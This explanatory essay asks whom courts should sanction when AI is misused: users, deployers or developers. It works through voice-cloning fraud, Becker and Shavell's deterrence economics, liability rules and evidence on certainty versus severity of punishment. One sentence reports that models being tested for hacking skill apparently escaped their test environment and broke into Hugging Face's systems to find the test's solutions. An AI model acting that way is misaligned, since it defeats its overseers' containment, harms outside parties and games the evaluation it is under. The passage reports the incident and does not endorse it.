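# Which parties to sanction when AI misuse involves both users and developers

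## Who can be sanctioned when AI is misused?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an artificial intelligence system to break the law or harm other people. Examples include cloning a stranger's voice to trick her relatives out of money and having a chatbot write malicious software. The user is the obvious party to sanction, but rarely the only one. A firm offered the system, and the same firm or another built the model that runs it. A court or regulator can sanction any or all of them. The choice affects how much misuse happens, what enforcement costs and whether victims get their money back.

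The economic theory of sanctions began with *Crime and Punishment* (1968), in which Gary Becker asked how much a society should spend on catching offenders and how heavily it should punish them. He assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time. A would-be offender therefore cares about both the probability of a penalty (its *certainty*) and its size (its *severity*). Multiplying the two gives the *expected sanction*, so a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine is an expected sanction of $100. The simplest version of the theory has one offender facing one state. AI misuse adds firms that did not commit the offence but may have been able to stop it.

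### The user, the deployer and the developer

The *user* is the person who gives the AI system its instructions, the *deployer* is the firm that offers the system to users, and the *developer* is the firm that trained the model. (European lawyers use the second word differently. Under the EU's AI Act a "deployer" is whoever puts a system to use at work, so the duties that *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) describes for deployers of high-risk systems, such as following the instructions and having competent people oversee the system, fall on the customer and not on the vendor.)

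Political theorists and computer ethicists have long used the term "problem of many hands" for the difficulty of deciding who is responsible when harm passes through several parties. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, suggests considering what each party could have done to prevent the harm and what resources it has to repair it. A party's ability to prevent harm depends on what it knows about the system and whether it can change how the system works. Two voice-cloning products, which copy a person's voice from a recording, show how much parties can differ in their ability to prevent and repair harm.

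ElevenLabs sells synthetic speech online. It trains its own models, so it is both developer and deployer, and its customers' recordings and scripts pass through computers it controls. According to ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026), the firm screens uploaded samples and tries to block clones of public officials, candidates and celebrities. It can compare a sample with a live recording of the customer reading a newly generated script, which makes it harder to clone an absent person's voice. Automated filters look for scams and can block some content before audio is generated, and the firm can trace finished audio to the account that made it. According to its *Safety* page, ElevenLabs also vets customers at sign-up, bans serious violators and refers crimes to the police.

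The firm cannot see a user's purpose. A daughter who clones her father's voice for a birthday video and a thief who clones it for a ransom call may start from the same recording. ElevenLabs concedes that its safeguards sometimes block honest customers and miss dishonest ones. The firm can also act too late. In January 2024 it banned the account behind a fake Joe Biden message urging people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary, as Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024) reported in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs*, but the message had already gone out. Firms also do not always act when they can. In *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, the American consumer group Consumer Reports found that four of the six failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

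Deployers often rent their models from a separate developer, and each party then holds different information about the user. *Safety best practices*, OpenAI's guide for firms that build products on its models, advises them to make users log in, to ask for a credit card or identity card to reduce the risk further, and to send a "safety identifier" with each request. The deployer creates this code by scrambling the user's name or email address, so OpenAI sees what an unnamed person asks for, while the deployer knows the name. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the firm can block a single identifier from its models, and it currently has no way to reverse the block. If a deployer's traffic is repeatedly flagged, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI can cut off the whole deployer.

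This arrangement has gaps. The identifiers are optional, and without them OpenAI has little ability to tell which of a deployer's customers is responsible. A blocked user can return under a new account unless the deployer prevents it. So far, the stated targets of the blocks are suspicious requests in biology and chemistry, not fraud. Deployers are also limited, because they can close an account but cannot retrain another company's model. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024) points out that the firm in contact with the user may lack the knowledge, technical capacity or power to correct a bad output.

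Most of these controls disappear with an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) is a family of speech models given away for research. On 25 August 2025, Microsoft released a version that could generate up to 90 minutes of speech in as many as four voices. On 5 September it removed the text-to-speech code from its public repository after finding people using the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose. The withdrawal covered only Microsoft's own copy. *vibevoice-models*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists a copy of a larger version that someone had uploaded the day before, along with a community edition of the deleted code. In its *gpt-oss model card*, OpenAI warned that determined attackers could retrain its open models to get past their refusals, and that it would then be unable to add safeguards or revoke access.

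When a fraudster runs such a model on his own computer, no deployer holds his account, logs his requests or can refuse them, so the developer must take any measures against him before release. If another firm offers the same model as an online service, that firm becomes the deployer and can see roughly what ElevenLabs sees, but the developer still sees none of it.

### Where misuse ends

Misuse requires a person with a harmful purpose, however much of the work the AI does. Someone who tells an AI agent (a system that plans and takes actions by itself) to empty strangers' bank accounts is misusing it, even if the agent chooses the method. Misuse does not include a user's good-faith reliance on a wrong answer, or harm that an agent causes without anyone's harmful instruction. For example, OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July 2026 that models it was testing for hacking skill had escaped their test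 environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to find the test's solutions. Such cases raise hard questions about the developer's responsibility, but they involve no malicious user whose punishment a court could weigh against the developer's.

### The sanctions and what they cost

A *sanction* is any penalty that the law can impose. Sanctions include damages paid to the victim, fines paid to the state, prison, injunctions (court orders to do something or stop doing it), and bans on a person or firm carrying on an activity. When ElevenLabs closes an account, it is taking a precaution rather than imposing a sanction in this sense, though the customer may feel punished. Sanctions on firms are supposed to encourage such precautions.

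Economic theory distinguishes sanctions that transfer money from sanctions that impose a net loss on society. In their work on fines and imprisonment, the legal economists Polinsky and Shavell assume that a fine causes no net loss, because somebody else receives what the payer loses. Prison does cause one, because the state has to run the building and the prisoner suffers without directly benefiting anyone else. Catching the offender uses up resources whichever penalty follows. The assumption about fines is an idealisation, since lawyers and courts charge for their time, but the contrast with prison is still reasonable. Damages, like fines, are a transfer.

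Injunctions and bans are harder to classify. A judge can order a voice-cloning service to shut down at little direct expense, and no money changes hands. But the shutdown harms people who used the service lawfully, including those who lost the ability to speak through illness or accident and use a synthetic copy of their old voice. A narrower injunction, such as an order to verify that the speaker consents to the clone, harms these users much less, although the firm has to pay for the checking.

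Fines, unlike prison terms, are limited by what the offender owns. Firms usually have more assets than individual users, which is one practical reason plaintiffs pursue them. A firm cannot go to prison, however, so the only sanctions available against the firm itself are payments and orders.

### Rules for deciding who pays

Two rules determine whether a party is liable. Under *strict liability*, a party pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Under *negligence*, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. For example, a voice-cloning firm that checked every sample with reasonable care would still pay for harm it caused under strict liability, but not under negligence.

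One classic argument for strict liability, which has little to do with carelessness, is that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost over everyone who buys the product. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) traces this argument to Justice Roger Traynor's reasoning in a 1944 California case. The EU will apply strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026. A customer's bad behaviour does not automatically excuse a maker who is answerable for the product's design. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that established product law requires makers to design against misuse they could reasonably foresee, though the user's conduct can also limit the maker's responsibility.

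Two further rules determine how liable parties divide the damages. Suppose a victim loses $10,000, and a court assigns 90% of the fault to the fraudster and 10% to the service he used. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim may collect the whole $10,000 from either of them. In practice she collects from the service, which can then try to recover $9,000 from the fraudster. Under *proportionate liability*, each pays only its own share, so the service owes her $1,000 and she has to seek the remaining $9,000 from the fraudster. If he has vanished or has no money, the service bears that $9,000 loss under the first rule and the victim bears it under the second.

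A jury may assign some fault to the AI system itself, which has no money and cannot be a defendant. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* notes that if a court treats the system like an employee of the deployer, the deployer takes on the system's entire share under either of the two sharing rules. This imputed or vicarious liability covers only the system's share, so the human fraudster remains responsible for their 90%.

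### An invented example

The following numbers are made up for a hypothetical voice-cloning service and are round to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Invented quantity | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Accounts on the hosted service | 1,000,000 |
| Accounts whose holders commit fraud, once each per year | 1,000 |
| Victim's loss per fraud | $10,000 |
| Fraudster's gain per fraud | $4,000 |
| Fraudster's assets that a court can seize | $5,000 |
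| Chance that a given fraudster is caught and sanctioned | 2% |

Victims lose $10 million a year in total, or $10 for each account on the service, and about 20 of the 1,000 fraudsters face any consequence. Each fraud costs the victim more than the fraudster gains, so none of these offences does more good than harm. Economists do ask whether some speeding does more good than harm, since the driver may be rushing to a hospital. Actual frauds can be far larger. IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as a Bank CEO and Cloned a Lawyer's Voice* (2026) reports that criminals used a cloned voice and a fake WhatsApp identity to get $108 million in transfers out of the bank Fideuram, about €36 million of which remained unrecovered.

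### Aims that pull against each other

People want at least three things from a system of sanctions: less harm, low enforcement costs, and blame for whoever deserves it. In the hypothetical case, these goals favor sanctioning different defendants.

The 1,000 fraudsters deserve blame because they chose the victims and lied to them. But they are hard to find, since there are 999 honest customers for each fraudster. The police now catch 20 a year and would have to catch 200 to raise the chance of a sanction from 2% to 20%. Prison might deter a fraudster who has only $5,000 to lose, but prisons cost money to build and staff.

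The service is much easier to find than the fraudsters because it is one defendant with a known address, and it may be able to stop a fraud before it happens. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) restates the standard result from Shavell's economics of accidents: liability should fall on the party that can reduce the harm most cheaply, and when several parties can reduce it, any that face no liability will tend to do too little. By that reasoning, a court should put pressure on the service whenever the service can block frauds cheaply, regardless of its guilt. But the service deceived nobody, and it would pass some of the burden to its 999,000 honest customers through higher prices or more checks before they can use it.

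Negligence is one attempt at a compromise, since the service pays only if it did too little to prevent the fraud, and a firm that skips basic checks deserves more blame than one that makes them. But a negligence rule also adds to the cost of enforcement, because a court has to decide how much checking would have been reasonable for the product at the time of the fraud, and lawyers and experts have to be paid to argue that point.

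## How large should a sanction be, and how often must it be applied?

On the hypothetical voice-cloning service, police catch about 20 of the 1,000 fraudsters each year, so the penalties for those 20 have to deter everyone else who is considering fraud. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, argued in 1789 that the less likely a penalty is, the larger it must be. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, recount that the subject then received almost no attention until the late 1960s. Becker took up a question Bentham had not asked, how hard the state should try to catch offenders, and treated the chance of catching them as something a society sets by how much it spends on police and prosecutors.

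### What an offender weighs

Becker's offender compares what he stands to gain with the expected sanction. Write *g* for the gain, *f* for the fine and *p* for the probability of having to pay it. Economists call a person *risk neutral* if he cares only about the average outcome, so that losing $100 for certain and taking a 1% chance of losing $10,000 are the same to him. Such a person offends if

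*g* > *p* × *f*

and otherwise does not. A fraudster who stands to make $4,000, with a 2% chance of a $5,000 fine, is comparing $4,000 with $100.

The state has more to weigh. Becker adds up everything that crime costs and looks for the policy with the smallest total:

*L* = *D*(*O*) + *C*(*p*, *O*) + *b* × *p* × *f* × *O*

Here *O* is the number of offences, which falls as *p* or *f* rises. *D* is the harm they do minus what offenders gain from them, *C* is the cost of catching and convicting people, and the last term is the cost of the punishments. The multiplier *b* is about zero for fines, which only transfer money, and greater than one for prison.

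Becker observes that if deterrence were the only aim, the state could raise the probability of punishment, *p*, close to 1, set the punishment, *f*, above the offender's gain, and reduce offences almost at will. But police and prisons cost money, so the policy with the lowest total cost of crime and enforcement usually leaves some offences unprevented. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, calls this an optimal amount of crime.

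### Harm divided by probability

Take a judge who can set the fine but has no say over the police budget, so that *p* is fixed. If offenders are risk neutral and can pay, the best fine is

*f* = *h* / *p*

where *h* is the harm. Multiplying this fine by *p* gives an expected fine equal to the harm, so a person offends only if he gains more than others lose. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, gives simple cases: a harm of $100 calls for a fine of $200 if half the offenders pay, and $400 if a quarter do.

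A fine below *h*/*p* (the harm divided by the probability of being sanctioned) fails to deter acts that do more harm than good, while a fine above it can deter acts worth doing. Shavell gives the example of a lost hiker who, fearing a penalty for breaking in, stays out of an empty cabin that has a telephone. Fraud has no equivalent case, so setting the fine too high does not deter anything useful, provided the court fines the right person.

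Imposing the fine costs something too. If the state spends *k* each time it collects one, then an offence costs society the harm *h* plus a probability *p* of having to spend *k*. The best fine becomes

*f* = *h* / *p* + *k*

With a harm of $100, a 50% chance of a penalty and a collection cost of $5, the fine is $205, which is the harm divided by the chance of a penalty, plus the collection cost. Only the harm is divided by that chance, because it occurs whether or not anyone pays, while the state spends the collection cost only when someone does.

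Polinsky and Shavell extend the rule to cases that can fail after the investigation has begun. They divide each cost by the probability, when society incurs it, that the offender will end up paying. Suppose police identify 4% of the voice-cloning fraudsters and prosecutors win half of those cases, which gives the 2% overall. Suppose each investigation and prosecution costs $10,000 and collecting a fine costs $1,000. The fine should be $10,000/0.02 for the harm, plus $10,000/0.5 for the investigation and prosecution, plus $1,000 for collection, or $521,000. Nearly all of that is for the harm. The fine excludes costs that do not rise with one more case, such as a computer system for tracing calls, and the offender's own legal fees, which he already bears.

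### The case for rare, ruinous fines

Suppose the state can choose *p* as well as *f*. Shavell imagines a population in which everyone owns $10,000 and an offender has a 10% chance of paying a $1,000 fine, so the expected fine is $100. If the state doubles the fine to $2,000 and halves the chance to 5%, risk-neutral people are deterred just as much, but the state needs fewer police. It can keep raising the fine and lowering the chance until the fine reaches $10,000 and the chance falls to 1%. It cannot go further because it cannot collect more than a person owns.

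So the cheapest way to deter risk-neutral people by a given amount is to catch very few offenders and fine them as much as possible. Becker saw that *p* should then be close to zero, although he did not formally consider a limit on fines. Later writers concluded that the fine should equal the offender's entire wealth.

The state should set the expected fine below the harm, because enforcement costs money. Suppose the harm in Shavell's example is $100, so that a 1% chance of losing $10,000 matches it. If the state cuts the chance to 0.99%, the expected fine falls to $99. The only new offenders are people who gain between $99 and $100 from doing $100 of harm, so each causes a net loss of less than a dollar, while the state saves some of its police budget. Further cuts are worthwhile until the extra net harm outweighs the savings. If catching people is expensive, the best policy may leave much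 harm undeterred, and if the harm is small enough, the state may do best not to enforce the law at all.

For this reason, a party's willingness to risk a fine, unlike its willingness to pay a price, doesn't show that its conduct is worthwhile. Shavell describes a firm with $100,000 in assets that could spend $10,000 to prevent $25,000 of pollution damage. Because the firm can lose no more than its assets, a 5% chance of a penalty means an expected loss of at most $5,000, so it pollutes. It comes out ahead only because tracing pollution is expensive, and others lose $25,000 so that it can save $10,000.

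Actual enforcement combines the low probabilities that the theory recommends with fines far below the maximum. Polinsky and Shavell cite American figures from the 1990s, when police made arrests for about 14% of burglaries and the tax authority audited 1.7% of individual returns. The usual civil penalty for underpaying tax was 20% of the unpaid amount, so each dollar of unpaid tax cost the taxpayer about two cents on average. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that governments could double many fines and cut enforcement costs without losing any deterrence.

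### Why fines should usually stop short of everything

The argument for maximal fines is valid, but it relies on assumptions that often fail. The most obvious is that offenders can pay the fine. Shavell considers a person who owns $5,000 and would gain $100 from an offence. If the chance of a penalty is 1%, the largest expected fine he can face is $50, so no fine will deter him. Cutting *p* and raising *f* works only until the fine equals the offender's wealth.

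Most people are *risk averse*, meaning they would rather lose $100 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $10,000. Polinsky and Shavell explain why this is a reason against ruinous fines, even though large, rare fines frighten risk-averse people more than small, frequent ones with the same average. Some people will offend anyway, and the risk they bear harms them and benefits nobody. Large, rare fines also bring in less revenue for the same deterrence. Suppose a 0.1% chance of a $10,000 fine deters a risk-averse person exactly as much as a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine. A state that switches from the second to the first collects an average of $10 per offence instead of $100, and taxpayers make up the difference. If they lose more than the state saves on police, the switch is a bad idea. Shavell suggests that the best fine for risk-averse people with $10,000 might be about $300.

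Few taxpayers would pay to spare a fraudster anxiety, so this objection has less force for fraud than for, say, parking. It has more force once courts make mistakes. Let *εA* be the chance that a court clears a guilty person whom the police have detected, and *εC* the chance that it convicts an innocent one. A person then offends if

*g* > (1 − *εA* − *εC*) × *p* × *f*

Wrongful acquittals lower the expected punishment for committing a crime, and wrongful convictions raise it for obeying the law, so both weaken deterrence. Honest people also far outnumber offenders, which leaves more room for wrongful convictions. If the authorities wrongly convicted one in 100,000 of the service's 999,000 honest customers each year, they would punish about ten innocent people alongside the 20 fraudsters, and a maximal fine would take everything those ten people had.

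Uniformly harsh penalties also remove any incentive to choose a lesser crime over a greater one, which economists call *marginal deterrence*. Stigler remarked in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974) that a thief who will lose his hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Similarly, if a fraudster who uses voice cloning would lose everything he owns whether he stole $500 or $50,000, the penalty gives him no reason to stop at $500. Penalties should therefore rise with the harm, so most must be below the maximum.

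The difficulty is that penalties for minor offences may have to be so low that more people commit them. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, accept this and conclude that for less harmful acts the expected penalty should rise by less than the harm does, and that some very minor acts should be legal. The state can also vary the probability of punishment instead of the penalty, for example by assigning more detectives to kidnappers who kill their victims than to those who do not.

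Often, though, the state cannot set a different probability of detection for each offence. A police officer at the roadside sees both drivers who litter and drivers who run red lights, and a fraud squad that traces cloned voices will find both the person who stole $200 and the gang that stole $2 million. Economists call this *general enforcement*. Suppose the state needs enough officers to catch a third of the worst offenders, whom it already punishes as hard as it can. Those officers will also catch about a third of the minor offenders, so a fine of three times the harm is enough to deter minor offences. Cutting the number of officers and raising the minor fines would save money, but it would weaken deterrence of the worst crimes, because the state cannot raise those penalties any further. Under general enforcement, then, only the most harmful acts call for the maximum penalty.

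Public opinion limits how large a sanction can be. If people think double parking deserves a fine of at most $100, and it takes an expected fine of $10 to discourage it, the state has to catch 10% of double parkers. With a $10,000 fine, it would need to catch only 0.1%. Very high sanctions can also make punishment less likely, because juries become reluctant to convict and offenders work harder at hiding.

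### When prison is worth its cost

Once a court has taken all of an offender's money, any further punishment has to take another form, usually prison. The order matters, since prison is the costlier sanction. Shavell gives the example of a person with $30,000 who faces a $20,000 fine and two years in prison. The state could raise the fine to $30,000 and shorten the term, perhaps to one year, and leave him equally unwilling to offend at a lower cost to everyone else. It follows that no prison term is justified until the fine has reached the offender's wealth, and that poorer offenders should serve longer terms for the same act, because they can pay less. (This will strike many people as unfair. In the model, the total burden on the two offenders is the same.)

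Shavell allows one exception. For a wealthy person, a day or two in jail might deter as well as a $10,000 fine and cost the state less than finding and seizing the money. Prison can also help when a court cannot see a fraudster's bank accounts. The court can set a high fine and jail anyone who does not pay, which gives those with hidden money a reason to pay. The drawback is that people who truly have no money go to prison.

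Even when a fine is already as large as the offender can pay, the state should add prison only if the harm that the extra threat prevents outweighs the cost of jailing those it fails to deter. That comparison favours prison when the harm is large, the offenders are poor and the chance of catching them is low.

The burden that imprisonment places on society also affects which liability rule works best. Suppose an act does 1,000 units of harm, and the state threatens anyone who commits it with a prison term that is as bad for him as losing 1,000. Under strict liability, people who would gain more than 1,000 go ahead, as they should, and the state jails them anyway. If society loses 1,500 from each term, counting the prisoner's suffering and the running of the prison, it bears that loss every time somebody does something worthwhile. Under a fault-based rule, the court punishes only acts that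 do more harm than good, and the threat deters people from committing them. In the ideal case nobody goes to prison, so the threat can be as severe as it needs to be without any loss to society.

A court applying such a rule must know the act's benefit as well as its harm, whereas strict liability requires it to know only the harm. This is easy for deliberate fraud, because no plausible benefit could excuse it. Criminal law mostly works this way, making imprisonment depend on the wrongfulness of the act and not only on its result.

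In practice, people are still imprisoned because courts make mistakes and cannot tell which offenders a threat will deter. Shavell imagines an act that does 100 units of harm and a maximum sanction of 50. One group gains 40 from the act and would be deterred by a sanction of 40, while another gains 70 and would offend regardless. If the court cannot tell the groups apart, it has to threaten both with 40 or threaten neither. It should threaten both if the first group is large enough to justify punishing members of the second, whom the threat does not deter.

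Long sentences are also a poor substitute for likely ones if the early part of a sentence is the worst. Suppose the first year in prison does 100 units of harm to a person, because of the shock and the stigma, and the second does 50. A certain one-year term then does 100 units of harm, while a 50% chance of two years does only 75 on average. To get the same deterrence from the longer, less likely sentence, the state would have to imprison people for more years in total. Becker similarly took the common belief among judges that certainty matters more than severity as a sign that offenders prefer risk. Researchers have since studied at length whether that belief is true.

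### Punishing only the fraudster

In the voice-cloning example, suppose only the fraudster can be sanctioned. Each fraud does $10,000 of harm and the chance of a sanction is 2%, so the fine under the *h*/*p* rule is $500,000. But the fraudster has only $5,000. Even if the court takes all of it, his expected fine is $100, or 1% of the harm, which does almost nothing to deter him when he makes $4,000.

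To make the fraud unprofitable, the expected sanction has to reach $4,000. At the current 2% chance of being caught, the total sanction has to be as bad for the fraudster as losing $200,000. The first $5,000 can be money, but the other $195,000 has to come from prison. If police caught more fraudsters, a shorter prison sentence would be enough.

| Chance of a sanction | Total sanction needed | Most the court can collect | Left for prison to supply |
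| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | $200,000 | $5,000 | $195,000 |
| 10% | $40,000 | $5,000 | $35,000 |
| 20% | $20,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| 40% | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 80% | $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 |

The table is based on a fraudster who is risk neutral and has spent or hidden the $4,000 before anyone catches him. If the court could seize the $4,000 as well, he would have $9,000 to lose, and a fine alone would work at a probability of about 44% instead of 80%.

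Becker measures a prison term in money, as the earnings a prisoner loses plus the value he puts on his freedom. If this fraudster would pay $39,000 to avoid each year in prison, then $195,000 is equivalent to a five-year term, or a longer one if the later years bother him less. If the chance of a sanction is 20%, the term drops to less than five months.

A five-year sentence for a $10,000 fraud is worth its cost only if it deters other people. Shavell put the cost of keeping one American in prison at about $24,000 a year in 2000. If courts sent 20 people a year to prison for five years each and fraud continued as before, the cost would eventually level off at $2.4 million a year, and victims would still be losing $10 million. Imprisoning these offenders just to stop them from committing more fraud is not worthwhile either. By the usual economic test, that purpose justifies keeping a person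 in prison only while the harm he would do outside exceeds the cost of holding him, and each of these fraudsters does $10,000 of harm a year.

The alternative in the bottom row needs no prison, but police would have to catch 800 of every 1,000 fraudsters, 40 times as many as they do now. The cheapest combination lies somewhere between the two. Finding it would require knowing how fast the cost of detection rises as police catch more fraudsters, and it probably rises fast when people can open an account from anywhere under a false name.

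### Should the criminal's gain count?

Becker subtracts offenders' gains when he calculates the cost of crime. If a fraudster gains $4,000 and the victim loses $10,000, the net loss is $6,000. Stigler doubted this approach, asking what evidence there was that society puts any positive value on what a murderer, rapist or arsonist gets out of the crime. He could think of only trivial exceptions, such as an arsonist who warms the neighbouring houses. He proposed the simpler goal of as much obedience to the law as society thinks it can afford.

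Polinsky and Shavell write in a note that if the gains from some kind of conduct do not count, the state should want more deterrence of it, possibly complete deterrence, which tends to justify both a higher sanction and a higher probability. In the earlier example, where people gained $99.50 from doing $100 of harm, each offence cost society 50 cents when gains were included. Without them it costs the full $100, so the case for deliberately tolerating some offences is much weaker. The *h*/*p* rule also loses its justification, which was to allow offences that brought the offender more gain than the harm they did. If no gain can justify the act, the expected sanction should exceed the largest gain that any offender could make, unless achieving this costs too much.

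Every voice-cloning fraudster does more harm than they gain, so whether their gains count affects only how much is worth spending to stop them. Preventing all 1,000 frauds is worth $6 million a year if the gains count and $10 million if they do not, so a programme that did it for $8 million would be worthwhile only if the gains are excluded.

Becker narrows this gap in a footnote. Theft is more than a transfer, because thieves put time and equipment into it and run risks. If crime is a competitive business, the value of those inputs roughly equals the victims' losses. On that reasoning, most of the fraudster's $4,000 compensates him for his hours on the telephone, and the true cost of the fraud is close to $10,000 even if his gains are counted.

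Whatever its moral standing, the offender's gain determines whether a sanction deters him. The $200,000 sanction in the table deters a fraudster who makes exactly $4,000, but not one who makes $4,500. Shavell warns against tying sanctions to gains for this reason. If an act gains the offender $1,000 and does $1 million of harm, a court that underestimates his gain and fines him $950 leaves him $50 ahead, even if he is certain to be caught. In the fraud example, a sanction of $500,000, the harm divided by the probability, would deter any fraudster who expected to make less than $10,000, and the court would not need to know his gain.

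## Does certain punishment deter more than severe punishment?

In Becker's model, certainty and severity are interchangeable for a risk-neutral offender. The judges he mentioned thought certainty mattered more, and most researchers who have reviewed the evidence since then agree, though it supports a narrower claim. There is fairly good evidence that adding years to long sentences deters little additional crime and that visible police prevent crime, but much less that solving more crimes after the event deters anyone. Police would need to provide this last kind of certainty to deter an anonymous fraudster.

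### Police numbers and sentence lengths

Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, reviewed roughly the previous twenty years of economic research and found considerable evidence that crime falls when there are more police or better legal jobs, but far less evidence that it falls when penalties get harsher. Tyler (2025), whose review focuses on how people perceive the risk of punishment, ranks likelihood first, speed second and severity last.

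The most cited review is by the criminologist Daniel Nagin. The National Institute of Justice, in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), summarised his 2013 essay "Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century" for American policymakers, telling them that the certainty of being caught is "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Nagin, in *Deterrence*, a later restatement, is more careful about what "certainty" means. The probability of a sanction is a product:

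*P*(sanction) = *P*(arrest) × *P*(prosecution, if arrested) × *P*(conviction, if prosecuted) × *P*(sanction, if convicted)

In Becker's model, the chance of being caught and the chance of conviction once caught affect an offender only through their product. If police identify 4% of voice-cloning fraudsters and prosecutors win half the cases, doubling either figure raises the chance of a sanction from 2% to 4%. Nagin notes that nearly all the evidence concerns the chance of being caught. He concludes that the certainty of *arrest* deters, and that nobody has shown the same for policies such as mandatory prison terms after conviction. One possible reason is that an arrest is itself a penalty, since a person can lose his job and his family's respect whatever the court does later.

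The best evidence on whether police deter crime comes from sudden changes in policing that were unrelated to the crime rate. In September 1944, German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the entire police force. Robbery and other street crimes rose sharply, while fraud was less affected. In 2002 and 2003, police in Washington increased their presence around the National Mall whenever the government raised its terrorism alert, by about half according to anecdotal reports, and crime there fell. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, Sherman and Weisburd had police double their patrols at some of the city's highest-crime addresses and junctions, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13% compared with similar places.

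Nagin attributes most of this effect to officers acting as *sentinels*, whose presence prevents crimes. He finds little evidence that officers deter much as *apprehension agents*, who catch offenders afterwards. Studies found that responding rapidly to emergency calls did not lead to more arrests, perhaps because most people call well after the offender has left. Better detective work probably does not raise the risk of arrest much either.

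Nagin singles out five studies on sentence length as convincing. Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski ran a randomised trial with people who had not paid court fines, and found that the imminent threat of a short spell in jail was a powerful incentive to pay. Helland and Tabarrok found a moderate effect from California's "three strikes" law, under which a third conviction could bring 25 years or more. Raphael and Ludwig found no apparent effect when federal prosecutors in Richmond, Virginia, began seeking much longer sentences for gun crimes by people with felony records. Lee and McCrary used Florida records to test whether offending drops suddenly at 18, when young people move to the harsher adult courts, and found a drop too small to distinguish from zero. Hjalmarsson studied the same transition using a national survey and also found no convincing change in behaviour.

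Nagin interprets these results to mean that added jail time deters less as sentences get longer, so the first weeks in jail deter but a twentieth year adds almost nothing to the nineteenth. In a review for economists, Nagin (2013) judged that lengthening already long sentences has "at most" a modest deterrent effect. Durlauf and Nagin concluded that governments could probably reduce crime at no extra cost by moving money from prisons to police, though they called this conclusion tentative.

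### What happened under California's three-strikes law

Harsh sentencing laws usually arrive when crime is already changing, so comparing crime rates before and after is weak evidence of their effect. Helland and Tabarrok avoided this problem by comparing two groups of Californians who had been tried for a second "strike", a serious or violent felony. One group was convicted of it, while the other was convicted of a lesser felony and so had only one strike. The groups were similar in age, race and time spent in prison, and differed mainly in the punishment they would face for another felony conviction. Arrest rates were about 20% lower in the two-strike group.

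This is good evidence that a very large threat deters some people, but also that each added year deterred little. Suppose the next felony would otherwise have meant five years in prison. The law then raised the sentence by 400% and reduced arrests by 20%. That is an *elasticity* (the percentage change in one thing for each 1% change in another) of −0.05. Helland and Tabarrok calculated that the cost of imprisoning third-strikers for 25 years or more probably far exceeded the benefit of the crimes avoided.

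Three-strikes laws may also have led to more homicides. Twenty-four states passed them between 1993 and 1995, and Marvell and Moody (2001) associated them with 10–12% more homicides in the short run and 23–29% more in the long run. They suggest that a few criminals who feared the longer sentence killed victims and witnesses to avoid being identified. They found little evidence that other crime fell enough to compensate. The increase seems large for a few criminals to have caused, but the mechanism is the failure of marginal deterrence that Stigler warned about.

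### The Italian pardon

Stronger evidence for severity comes from Italy. In July 2006, because prisons were badly overcrowded, the Italian parliament cut three years from the sentences of most people who had committed their crimes before that May. Almost 22,000 of them were released on 1 August. Those who committed a new crime within five years, and were sentenced to more than two years for it, would also have to serve the time the pardon had spared them.

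Drago, Galbiati and Vertova (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Prison*, saw that this set the penalty for reoffending almost at random. If two men had the same original sentence but one entered prison a year earlier, he might have one year left to serve on the day of the pardon and the other two. If each then committed a robbery carrying ten years, the first would face eleven years and the second twelve. Their dates of entry were close to random, so any difference in their behaviour should come from the pardon.

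The researchers followed 20,950 former prisoners for seven months, during which 11.5% returned to prison on a new charge. Each additional month of suspended sentence lowered that chance by 0.16 percentage points. To calculate an elasticity, they estimated the expected punishment for a new crime by adding the average original sentence (about 39 months) to the average suspended one (14.5 months), for a total of 53.5 months. One month is 1.9% of that total, and 0.16 points is 1.4% of 11.5%, so the elasticity is about −0.74. Over a full year, they estimated −0.43 to −0.47, still a much larger effect than three-strikes sentences seem to have.

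This result may not reflect deterrence alone, because men with longer suspended sentences had also spent less time in prison, and the data cannot separate the two. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving points out that these men may have reoffended less because they spent fewer months in a crowded prison that makes people worse. Drago and his colleagues assume that time served has no effect on reoffending, and cite a study from the US state of Georgia in which longer stays reduced it. If that holds in Italy, their figure understates deterrence. However, Nagin's review with two co-authors found that prison either makes no difference to reoffending or slightly increases it, and an increase would make the figure too high.

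The effect was similar for people under 25 and for older people, but close to zero for those with original sentences above 69 months, who had presumably committed the worst crimes. Drago and colleagues also warn that people who have never been to prison might respond differently. A separate study, *Prison Conditions and Recidivism* by Drago, Galbiati and Vertova, found no compelling evidence that harsher prison conditions deter people from reoffending.

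The Italian result is hard to reconcile with the view that certainty always matters more. Doubling patrols in Minneapolis cut calls to the police by 6–13%, an elasticity of about −0.1, which is much smaller than the Italian study's −0.74. The two figures are not really comparable, because doubling patrols does not double an offender's chance of arrest, and the Italian study counted reoffending by convicts rather than calls to the police. However, none of the studies Nagin singles out raised certainty for one group and severity by the same proportion for a similar group, so the ranking of certainty above severity comes from comparing two separate bodies of research.

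### Swift, short sanctions: HOPE and its replication

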